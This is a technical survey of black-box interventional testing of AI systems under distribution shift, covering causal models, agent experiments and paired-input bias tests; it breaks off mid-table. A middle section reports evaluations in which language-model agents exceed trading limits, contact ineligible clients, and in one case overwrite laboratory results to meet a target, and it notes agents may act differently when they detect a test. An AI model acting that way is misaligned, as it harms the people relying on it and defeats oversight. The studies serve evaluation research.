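# Validating Black-Box AI Systems by Interventional Testing under Distribution Shift

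## What a black-box experiment can and cannot measure

Interventional testing studies an AI system from the outside. An evaluator changes one thing in the system's input or surroundings, keeps the rest the same, and records how the system's behaviour changes. Developers, regulators and independent testers want to use such experiments to predict what the system will do once people rely on it, but the conditions of use rarely match those of the test. Users ask about subjects, write in languages, or connect the system to tools that the test did not include. Researchers call such a difference *distribution shift*, which means that the inputs differ, the correct answers to the same inputs differ, or both.

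Many evaluators test AI systems from the outside because developers give them no further access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and the ability to train it further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators of the most capable models often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to use it. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's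 Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers decide whether to grant even this much access.

An evaluator with only black-box access can still run a real experiment. They can repeat a query as often as necessary and test cases that have not yet come up in use, without a theory of how the system works inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) contrasts this with an audit of a firm's human hiring. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is true for identical inputs to an identical system but little else. Casper and colleagues stress that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators choose inputs by rules of thumb, which biases the results. Evaluators also cannot examine the system's components separately, so when a chatbot refuses a request, they may not be able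 to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

### Observation and intervention

Observing a system is a poor substitute for experimenting on it, as a small maze experiment shows. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) placed two trained agents in a corridor that ended in a left and a right arm, with a reward pill in one of them. The floor was either grass or sand, and each floor type always appeared with the pill on the same side. The agents behaved alike under these conditions, each going left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left.

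The experimenters then moved the pill at random without setting the floor type. Agent B still followed the pill with probability 0.996, but when the pill was on the left, agent A went left with probability only 0.536, close to chance. When the experimenters set the floor type instead, agent B split about evenly. Agent A had learned to choose by the floor, and went to the side that floor had always indicated with probability 0.996 for one floor and 0.987 for the other.

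The notation distinguishes the two situations. $P(T=\text{left} \mid R=\text{left})$ is the probability that the agent ends on the left, given that the pill is there. $P(T=\text{left} \mid do(R=\text{left}))$ is the same probability when somebody puts the pill there, regardless of what would otherwise determine its position. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) interprets the *do* expression as the frequency an outcome would have if a condition were enforced uniformly over the population.

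A structural causal model makes the difference computable. It is a list of equations, one for each variable, stating how the variable's causes and some random influence produce its value. For the maze, let $C$ be the hidden choice of layout, $F$ the floor, $R$ the pill's location, $T$ the arm the agent picks, and $U_C$ and $U_T$ the random influences:

$$C = U_C, \quad F = f_F(C), \quad R = f_R(C), \quad T = f_T(F, R, U_T)$$

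The intervention $do(R=\text{left})$ deletes the equation for $R$ and writes "$R=\text{left}$" in its place. The other equations stand. Since $R$ no longer depends on $C$, the pill's location carries no information about the floor, and the two probabilities come apart. With the pill on the left, write $q_1$ for the chance that the agent goes left on the floor that accompanies a left-hand pill in the original maze, and $q_2$ for the same chance on the other floor. Then:

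$$P(T=\text{left} \mid R=\text{left}) = 1 \cdot q_1 + 0 \cdot q_2$$

$$P(T=\text{left} \mid do(R=\text{left})) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, q_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, q_2$$

In the original maze, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the upper sum gives the other floor no weight. The lower sum gives each floor about half the weight. Agent A goes left on one floor and right on the other wherever the pill is, so the lower sum is near 0.5. We could not have estimated $q_2$ by observing the original maze, because a pill on the left never occurs with the other floor there.

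Pearl argues that a joint distribution does not determine how it would change if outside conditions changed. That information has to come from causal assumptions, which only experimental control can verify. An evaluator with black-box access has such control over the system's inputs.

### Environments and kinds of shift

The same equations define an environment, which is one set of conditions with its own distribution of inputs and outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) treats each environment as a structural causal model over a common set of variables. Two environments differ by a shift on a variable if they differ in the function that produces the variable, the distribution of its random influence, or both. Moving the pill independently of the floor is a shift on $R$.

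Machine learning researchers more often sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$ has changed. The table follows the formulas in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021), and the cartoon example comes from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
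|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the inputs | $P(y \mid x)$ | A classifier of cats and dogs learned from photos and now meets cartoons |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, the frequency of outcomes | $P(x \mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan |
| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the link from input to outcome | $P(x)$ | A tax reform changes the right answer to an old question |
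| Sub-population shift | The weights of the groups | The distribution within each group | The same kinds of user arrive in other proportions |

Concept shift, a change in the link from input to outcome, does the most damage. When only the inputs or the frequency of outcomes change, part of the process stays stable and statistical methods can often partly correct for the shift, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Under concept shift, those methods lose their guarantee. In the extreme case, every label in a yes-or-no task flips while the inputs stay the same, so a previously perfect classifier is wrong every time. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift, as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, is ill-defined where two environments share no inputs, since there is nothing on which to compare them.

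If a system's developer has frozen it, distribution shift changes only which inputs arrive and which responses count as correct. The system's response to a given input stays the same, provided that "input" covers everything the system reads, including earlier conversation, the operator's instructions and the output of its tools.

### Two unknowns in every prediction

Suppose that a system fails on 1% of the cases of type A and on 20% of the cases of type B, and that the standard of correctness holds still. A test set with 95% type A and 5% type B gives a failure rate of

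$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$$

In deployment the mix turns out to be 60% and 40%:

$$0.60 \times 1\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 8.6\%$$

The failure rate has more than quadrupled, and the system has not changed. This is a pure sub-population shift.

The failure rate on each type of input is a property of the system (given the standard of correctness), and more testing gives a more precise estimate of it. A thousand cases in the 95/5 mix include only 50 of type B. With about ten failures among them, the 95% interval for the type B rate is roughly 9% to 31%. If the type A rate is held at 1%, the predicted failure rate in deployment could be anywhere from 4% to 13%. An evaluator who can choose the inputs and runs 500 cases of type B instead narrows that range to between about 7% and 10%. It is therefore often better to test on a different mix from the one expected in deployment.

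Querying the system cannot reveal the share of type B in deployment, because that depends on what users later submit. For open-ended conversation, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) raises a further problem, arguing that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs does not make it an empirically justified account of use. Someone must state which population or process the test represents and why it suits the intended use. Without that, an evaluator can still make a conditional claim. In the example, the failure rate is 1% plus 19 percentage points times the share of type B, so it stays below 5% as long as type B makes up less than about 21% of cases. This claim is narrower than a forecast, but it identifies the share of type B as the quantity for an operator to monitor.

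Both versions assume that the failure rate within each type stays the same in deployment. Suppose half of the type B test cases failed at 5% and the other half at 35%, for an average of 20%. If the type B cases in deployment all resemble the harder half, the overall failure rate rises to 14.6%, and a breakdown of the test results into A and B would not have revealed that risk.

### Properties that nobody can change alone

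Evaluators who can choose inputs freely avoid confounding for anything they set directly. Confounding occurs when a third factor is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome. Evaluators can set an exact string of text directly, so sending one prompt rather than another is a well-defined intervention. But they usually want to know the effect of a property such as politeness or difficulty, rather than of one string. They can change such a property only by writing particular text, which also changes other properties.

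*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) presents a causal diagram for complaints sent to a company. A writer who means to be polite also chooses a length, topic and sentiment, all of which can affect how fast the company replies. Sending texts to readers at random removes confounding from outside the text, such as polite people having simpler complaints, but not confounding from other properties of the text itself. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) therefore separates two quantities. The *natural* effect of politeness includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, while the *isolated* effect is that of politeness alone, across all variations of the remaining text. An evaluator can use the natural effect to predict behavior in deployment if polite users write the way the test's polite prompts were written, but it misleads if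 their politeness comes with other writing habits.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested how a prompt's tone affects the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions. Dobariya and Kumar put prefixes in front of each question, ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly after very polite prefixes and 84.8% after very rude ones. The neutral prompts had no prefix, so they differed from the others in length as well as tone. Dobariya and Kumar name length and perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model) as other possible explanations. The experiment shows that these prefixes changed the score on these questions, but it leaves open whether rudeness caused the change.

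Difficulty is even harder to isolate. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, which they interpreted as a limit on reasoning. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a longer answer is not necessarily more difficult, since each move stays easy. A system that got each token (a word or fragment of a word) right with probability 0.9999 would complete 10,000 tokens without an error only about 37% of the time. Lawsen instead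 asked for a program that prints the moves and found high accuracy at 15 disks, but the test had few trials and was arguably a different task.

River Crossing, another of the puzzles, has a plainer fault. Pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who may be together. The larger versions used a boat for three, which makes the puzzle unsolvable beyond five pairs, so the models scored zero on impossible problems. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested only solvable cases and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs therefore did not measure difficulty. The Hanoi result held up better. The model still failed at around eight disks when it had to give only a few moves at a time, which removes the need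 for one long answer, though a full solution still requires every move to be right.

### From test result to prediction

A prediction based on a black-box experiment depends on three claims, each building on the one before: a test result, a causal claim about the system, and a statement about a new environment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials in which people work with AI tools, calls the matching requirements construct, internal and external validity, and emphasizes that satisfying one does not satisfy the next.

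The test result is valid only if the score measures the property it is named for and there are enough cases to distinguish the result from noise. River Crossing failed the first condition because a zero on an impossible puzzle does not measure reasoning. The causal claim requires that the intervention changed only the named property, or that any other changes had no effect on the outcome. The prediction requires the most assumptions, starting with the system responding in deployment as it did in the test. This fails if the system can recognise a test and acts differently there. Cases that occur in deployment must also have had some chance of appearing in the tests, their proportions must be known or at least bounded, and the standard of correctness must stay the same. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which starts from automated driving, finds failures at each step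 of a similar argument: events that do not represent the claimed capability, uncontrolled differences in how the data arose, and a deployment domain outside the scope of the claim.

Two later studies come close to testing whether the politeness result holds in new settings. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, put prefixes from the same set before 1,446 questions from a standard benchmark and gave them to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts tended to lower accuracy, the opposite of the first result. The effect was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects, and it largely faded when they pooled the subjects. Rohit Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, scored the quality of 22,500 responses in three languages and found that politeness helped on average, by up to 11%, but not in every language or model. A prediction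 from the first experiment that rude users would get better answers would have been wrong in most of these settings. Cai and colleagues changed both the questions and the models, so it is hard to tell why their result differed. Separating the two would require running the original 50 questions on the new models, or the new questions on GPT-4o.

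## Experiments on agents in altered environments

An *agent* is a system that acts repeatedly and whose actions affect what it observes next. Besides changing the opening prompt, an evaluator can therefore stop an episode halfway, move an object or push the agent off its path, and record what it does next. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind set out a method for such experiments and tried it on six small problems, including the grass-and-sand maze. They trace the idea of disturbing a black box to circuit theory and cybernetics. To this they added writing each hypothesis about a trained agent as a structural causal model and testing it by intervention.

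### A simulator that can rewind and branch

The method needs a simulator that runs the agent and its environment together and records every state, observation and action. All randomness comes from a seed, so the same seed replays exactly the same episode. The analyst can go back to any step, change one thing and let the episode continue. The new branch shares its past and its seed with the original, so any difference between them comes from the change.

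The analyst first experiments with the agent to form a hypothesis. They then choose a few variables, such as the floor type and the arm of the maze, and write down which could affect which. They run about 1,000 episodes, called rollouts, and count the outcomes to estimate the probabilities. An intervention can put the agent in a situation it would never have reached by itself, and such situations need separate rollouts.

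Déletang and colleagues start each estimate from a flat prior, under which every probability is equally likely. With two possible outcomes, $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts then give an estimate of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. In the maze, 1,000 rollouts split over four combinations of floor and pill leave about 250 for each combination. If all 250 succeed, the estimate is 251/252, or 0.996, so the 0.996 that recurs in the maze results may come from combinations in which every rollout succeeded.

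The analysts did not know how the agents had been trained, and they changed only the environment and the agents' behaviour. But rewinding an episode requires restoring the agent's memory, which an outside evaluator of a finished product may be unable to do. Rewinding is easier with a language model that stores nothing between calls, since the evaluator can edit the conversation and resend it.

### What observation could not have shown

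Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor indicated which side the pill was on, and it chose an arm by the floor. Agent B had trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position, and it followed the pill. The two agents looked equally competent until the experimenters moved the pill. In each rollout, the experimenters picked one of agent A's two training mazes at random, then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. Agent A reached a right-hand pill with probability 0.473 and was no more likely to reach it than a left-hand one.

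A test of memory used a similar maze in which a tile at the start indicated the arm with the reward. The agents could see no more than one tile away, so the cue was out of sight by the time they had to choose. One agent without internal memory still ended in the correct arm at least 97.7% of the time. The experimenters suspected that it walked along the wall on the correct side and used its own position as a reminder. To test this, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. An agent with internal memory still reached the correct arm 99.6% of the time, but the one without reached it only 10.7% of the time after one cue and 0.4% after the other. The two agents took almost the same paths when they were not pushed, so success at the task was not evidence of internal memory.

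In the reward-location test, one agent had trained with a reward anywhere in a square room and another with rewards only in the south. On test cases with rewards in the south, both did well. The experimenters then moved the reward around the room. The first agent collected it about 99% of the time everywhere, while the second depended heavily on the quadrant:

| Quadrant with the reward | Success of the agent trained in the south |
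|---|---|
| South | 0.986 |
| West | 0.711 |
| East | 0.507 |
| North | 0.230 |

The original test cases could not have revealed this, because they included no rewards in the other three quadrants. Déletang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a decline with distance from the familiar area. That fits the result for the north, but east and west are equally close to the south, so distance does not explain the gap between them. The researchers suggest dividing the room more finely to find where the agent fails.

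Observed frequencies can also hide an effect completely. In another test, the reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and the agent needed a key to open it. One agent got the reward in 97.4% of the episodes in which it took the key and 98.9% of those in which it did not. The rates were similar because the agent rarely skipped the key unless the door was already open. When the experimenters prevented it from taking the key, whether the door was open or closed, its success rate fell to 49.7%.

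The leader-and-imitator test asked which of two agents was copying the other. A red and a blue agent each stepped left or right at the same moment. The leader chose at random, and the imitator made the same choice about nine times in ten. Either agent could be the leader given the observed moves, so the probability of each hypothesis stayed at 0.5 however long anyone watched. The experimenters then forced the red agent to the left. If blue is the leader, it goes right half the time, and if it is the imitator, only about a tenth of the time. When blue goes right, Bayes' rule gives

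$$P(\text{blue leads}) \approx \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.83$$

The estimate from the rollouts was 0.823. If blue also went left, the probability that it was the leader fell only to 0.361, because a leader would go left half the time anyway. More trials would settle the question, since five matching responses to five forced moves would reduce that probability to about 5%.

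### The analyst's guesses

The experimenters had to notice the floor before they could test its effect. Déletang and colleagues admit that finding the confounding factor by eye will not work in general, and that it is unclear how to automate the search for hypotheses. Agent B's results show that it does not depend on the floor, but not whether a longer corridor or a differently shaped room would disrupt its behavior.

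The simulator must also allow the change the evaluator wants to make. An evaluator can alter prices in a simulated market and run the same day again, but not in a real one. Even with a good simulator, rare failures are easy to miss. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 episodes. Déletang and colleagues did not report confidence intervals, and they warn that estimates from limited samples can understate the risk of failure.

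Counterfactual claims, about what an agent would have done if a past situation had been different, can require still more. Suppose an analyst has one recording of an unknown agent taking a red reward while the right-hand gate was open, and wants to know whether it would have taken the red reward if the left-hand gate had been open instead. The experimenters could not rerun the episode, so they trained one agent to prefer red rewards and another to prefer green, and assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types. They then calculated a probability of 0.992 that it would have taken the red reward. This result depends on the assumption, because an agent that prefers red on the right and green on the left would have produced the same recording, and the reference population did not include one.

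### Methods that choose their own queries

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes a program that questions an agent that carries out plans and produces a readable model of it. Each query consists of a starting state and a sequence of actions, which the agent tries to carry out in a simulator. In the later formal version of the method, the response consists of the number of actions the agent completed and the state in which it ended. The model lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes, in terms chosen by the user.

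*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) describes a program that models what an agent can do by ruling out alternatives. An action may require a condition to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The program writes a candidate model for each possibility, finds a query for which the candidates predict different responses, and discards those that the agent's response contradicts. Each query is an intervention because the program sets the starting state, so the paper treats the resulting model as causal. Modeling what the agent can do is a more modest aim than recovering its whole world model from its choices.

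The earliest version needed a vocabulary that fitted the agent's actions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) relaxed this requirement by combining queries with recordings of the agent at work. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the approach to actions with uncertain results and identified conditions under which the program is guaranteed to find the correct model.

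A correct model becomes outdated if the agent changes through an update, further learning or damage. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that needed its battery at least half full to collect rock samples, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who do not know about the update will plan missions that fail. Recordings of the rover's successes may not reveal the problem, because a lost ability, unlike a new one, may not show up as new behaviour.

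The program DAAISy starts from the old model and a few recordings of the changed agent. It looks for actions that the old model cannot explain, which suggest new abilities. To detect lost abilities, it has the agent plan as efficiently as possible and checks whether its plans are longer than the old model's. If the old model could reach the same state in fewer steps, the agent has probably lost an ability. DAAISy then directs its queries at the parts of the model that these checks suggest are wrong.

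Nayyar and colleagues tested the program on six standard planning problems, using one recording of ten actions for each. When half of the model's entries had changed, DAAISy needed 61 queries for the rover problem, while learning the model from scratch took 316 to reach the same accuracy. For the smallest problem, a robot with grippers, the numbers were 6.5 and 15. With more queries, learning from scratch recovered the correct model every time, but DAAISy missed any change that the recording gave no sign of. When every entry had changed, its models were sometimes only about 50% accurate. The method also assumes that the program can observe the full state, that actions have deterministic results and that the old vocabulary still fits. A language model working with email and web pages will rarely meet these conditions.

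### Raising the target for language-model agents

Experiments on language-model agents, which are language models that can act through tools, usually test a hypothesis the researcher chose in advance. A common hypothesis is that an agent will break a rule that gets in the way of its goal. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested this in a simulated economy. Their agents used tools for tasks such as managing an investment portfolio or setting wages, and the program could check each use of a tool against a numerical limit.

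Ling and colleagues ran eight models three times each. Each run lasted 30 periods, and the agent remembered earlier ones. In one arm, the performance target rose after periods 10 and 20. In the control arm, it stayed at its first level. In the portfolio and wage tasks, no model broke the rules in the control arm or in the first ten periods of the rising-target arm. After the target rose in the portfolio task, an average of 87.5% of the agents' trades exceeded the permitted limit in periods 11 to 20, and 84.0% in periods 21 to 30. The table compares these results with separate portfolio cases that the same models had handled one at a time, without memory.

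| Model | Violations in one-off portfolio cases | Portfolio, periods 11–20 | Portfolio, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.3% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.6% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.3% | 90% | 76.7% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 100% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
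| o3-mini | 16.3% | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

The one-off cases were a poor guide to the longer task. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had the best records on the one-off cases but broke the portfolio limit almost every time under the higher targets. The comparison is rough because the one-off figures also include other kinds of violation, such as deceptive reporting. Behaviour in the portfolio task also did not predict behaviour in the wage task, where both models kept to the legal minimum throughout.

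Since the two arms differed only in the target, the change of target caused the violations, but which aspect of the change mattered is less clear. In the portfolio task, no permitted trade could meet the new target, so the agents faced both a higher target and a conflict with the rule. The wage task suggests that the conflict was decisive. There the cost target fell below the legal minimum wage only in the last ten periods (2,200 yuan against 2,320), and no model broke the rule before then. Ling and colleagues attribute the violations to sustained pressure, but they did not test agents that faced the highest target from the start, so the effect of the earlier periods is unknown. The agents might also have recognised that they were in a simulation, and might behave differently in a real firm.

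How often the models broke rules also depended on the source of the pressure. In the one-off cases about the portfolio limit, all eight models refused when a user explicitly asked them to exceed it. When they were given only a return target, two of them exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their trades. An evaluator who tested only explicit requests would therefore have judged the portfolio agents safe. Across all tasks, however, most models broke rules more often when a user asked them to.

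### One factor or several

A control arm helps only if the experimenter changes one thing between the arms. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of agents paid compensation to simulated customers under a quarterly cap of $40. The teams exceeded the cap through individually permitted payments in 21 of 30 episodes under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. Strong pressure combined different wording, different consequences on a dashboard and warnings from a manager, so nobody can tell which of them had an effect. With so few episodes, the difference could also be due to chance.

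*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) changed only what an agent's instructions said about its purpose. The agent had to email clients of a simulated Hong Kong investment firm while a manager pressed it six times for more recipients. It contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the instructions listed who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they mentioned only "client communications and quarterly reporting". (The abstract gives 2 instead of 4, but 2 is the result for three messages from the manager.) The clearer instructions reduced the harm but did not remove the tendency, since the agent still searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs that used them.

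Voroshilov also varied the firm's records, which changed which rule the agent relaxed in its searches. When ignoring investor status made many more contacts available, the agent ignored investor status and kept to the consent rule. When consent was the main obstacle, it relaxed the consent rule in every run. The same agent with the same instructions could therefore expose two firms to different legal risks. The study is a single-author preprint that used mainly one model, but it suggests that a firm should run such a test on its own data.

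Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, kept the files and tools of 40 scenarios the same and changed how the prompt presented a performance target. One version of each prompt instructed the agent to achieve the result, while the other only described what was at stake. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible, and MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Grok 4.20 committed violations in 69.2% of runs with the instruction and 56.4% without it. GPT-5.5 committed fewer violations with the instruction (17.5%) than without it (25.0%), but the difference is only three runs. Both versions put pressure on the agent, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pressure itself. Li and colleagues warn against using the rates to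 estimate how often such incidents occur in deployment.

Problems with tools can have a similar effect even without a demanding target. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), travel-planning agents satisfied fewer of the user's requirements when the task ran longer or when the experimenters made the tools unreliable.

Experimenters can change several factors in the same test if they randomise each one independently. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, did this with a mock online shop that showed a shopping agent eight products at a time. They shuffled the products' positions, assigned badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. From about 4,000 choices per model, they estimated a score $U_j$ for each product $j$, to which each feature contributes a fixed amount. The probability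 that the agent chooses a product is then

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the product's term by $e^{1.06} \approx 2.89$. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time therefore rises to $0.289/(0.9+0.289)$, or about 24%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raised the share from 10% to 43%.

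This formula assumes that a feature adds the same amount to the score whatever else is on the page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) casts doubt on this assumption, because its shopping agents responded much more strongly to price when the products had equal ratings. An estimate from a shop with varied ratings could therefore badly understate the effect of a price cut in a shop where all ratings are similar.

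In robustness checks, Allouah and colleagues found that position still mattered when the agent received a plain list of products instead of a web page, and that telling it to ignore position made little difference. Updating the model had a larger effect. The agent's preference switched from the bottom row of products to the top row when the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview.

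## Paired-input tests of language models

The mock-shop experiment varied several features of a page at once. Tests of language models more often use a simpler design, the *paired-input test*. The evaluator writes two inputs that differ in one feature, or *concept*, such as the name on a job application, and compares the model's outputs. The average difference over many pairs estimates how much the concept affects the output.

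### Estimating the effect of a concept

Suppose that a concept can take the value $a$ or $b$, and that $x_i^a$ and $x_i^b$ are the two versions of case $i$. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output as a number, such as 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. Over $n$ pairs, the estimated effect of changing $a$ to $b$ is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^b) - f(x_i^a)\right]$$

Both versions of a case contain the same qualifications, so a difference between strong and weak candidates cannot be mistaken for an effect of the name.

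Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. All other pairs add zero to the sum, so the estimated effect is

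$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split decisions would be equally likely to go either way. We would then expect about 698 in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 19, so chance does not plausibly explain 953. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

### The noise floor

Almost any change to a prompt can change a language model's answer, and many models vary their answers even when the prompt stays the same. An evaluator therefore needs a *noise floor*, the amount the answer changes when the concept being tested does not. They can measure it by running the same input again or by rewording it without changing its meaning.

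Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference of 0.8 points was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not strong evidence of gender bias.

Rerunning the same input can give too low a baseline for judging an edit's effect. Yang and colleagues edited the gender or writing style in 100 patient descriptions and asked two Llama 3.1 models whether each patient needed care. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had more effect than a rerun, but in 12 of those 14 it had no more effect than a rewording. The rewording should change about as much text as the edit does. On one question, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers,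 while rewording 60% changed 14%. But rewording a medical description can alter its meaning, which would set the baseline too high and hide a real effect.

The share of changed answers counts changes in both directions, so noise always inflates it. In the average effect $\hat{\tau}$, random changes tend to cancel, and noise mainly widens the margin of error. A measure that records direction can therefore detect a small but consistent effect that changes very few answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, but it lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the odds the model gives that answer) by about 0.5. They needed the model's answer probabilities to measure this shift, and many commercial products do not provide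 them.

Noise matters more when a small change in score can decide the outcome. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models score 572 CVs and shortlisted the top five in each pool. They ran the same CVs seven times and compared each run's shortlist with the one based on average scores. On average, 18.3% of the shortlist places changed for GPT-6.1 Sol and 29.6% for GPT-6 Luna. When they added a name or a statement of the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, between 3.7% and 14.8% of shortlisted candidates dropped out for GPT-6.1 Sol, and between 24.5% and 50.0% for GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator who ran each CV once could easily have mistaken this variation between runs for discrimination. The rerun figures are only an approximate baseline, because each rerun rescored every CV in the pool, while the demographic test rescored only the edited one.

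### Templates, contrast sets and edited reviews

Researchers developed most of these designs before chatbots came into wide use. The designs differ mainly in who writes the second input and what counts as a correct response to it.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that generates test cases from templates. A tester replaces words in a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" with lists of alternatives, and the program produces every combination. CheckList has three types of test:

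- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple cases with known answers. It does not need pairs.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a customer's message.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

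The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the simple negation tests, 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. These results are now of historical interest, but evaluators still use the same types of test.

The invariance and directional tests come from *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers use to check a relation between two outputs when they do not know a program's correct output. As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, such a test does not establish that either output is correct. For example, a hiring model that rejected everybody would pass every name-swap test. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes defining name swaps as metamorphic tests so that auditors can apply the same tests to many models.

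Contrast sets test the opposite ability, changing the answer when it should change. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually so that the correct answer changed. One edit turned "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" into "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, which gives credit only if a model answers every question in a group correctly. A model that gets 90% of single questions right, with independent errors, would pass only about 66% of groups of four. The researchers stress that although a failure reveals a fault, a model that passes may still fail on other edits near the same question.

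In both designs, the tester decides in advance how the output should respond. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) instead measured how large the response should be. The researchers paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people then rated each text from one to five stars, so the researchers could compare an edit's effect on human ratings with its effect on the predictions of BERT, an early language model.

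| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
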